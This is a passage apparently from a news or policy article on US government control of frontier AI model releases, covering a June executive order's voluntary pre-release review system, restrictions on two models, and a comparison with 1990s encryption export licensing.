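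The executive order of 2 June came closest to setting a procedure. It told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. It expressly ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. It also gave officials 60 days to devise classified tests of hacking ability and decide which models the system should cover. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days into that period, almost certainly before the tests were ready.

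In July Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but pointed to the voluntary system for now. When asked how the government would persuade the next developer to take part, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Encryption companies were in much the same position in the 1990s, when they negotiated with the NSA before applying for a licence, although its role was formally advisory.
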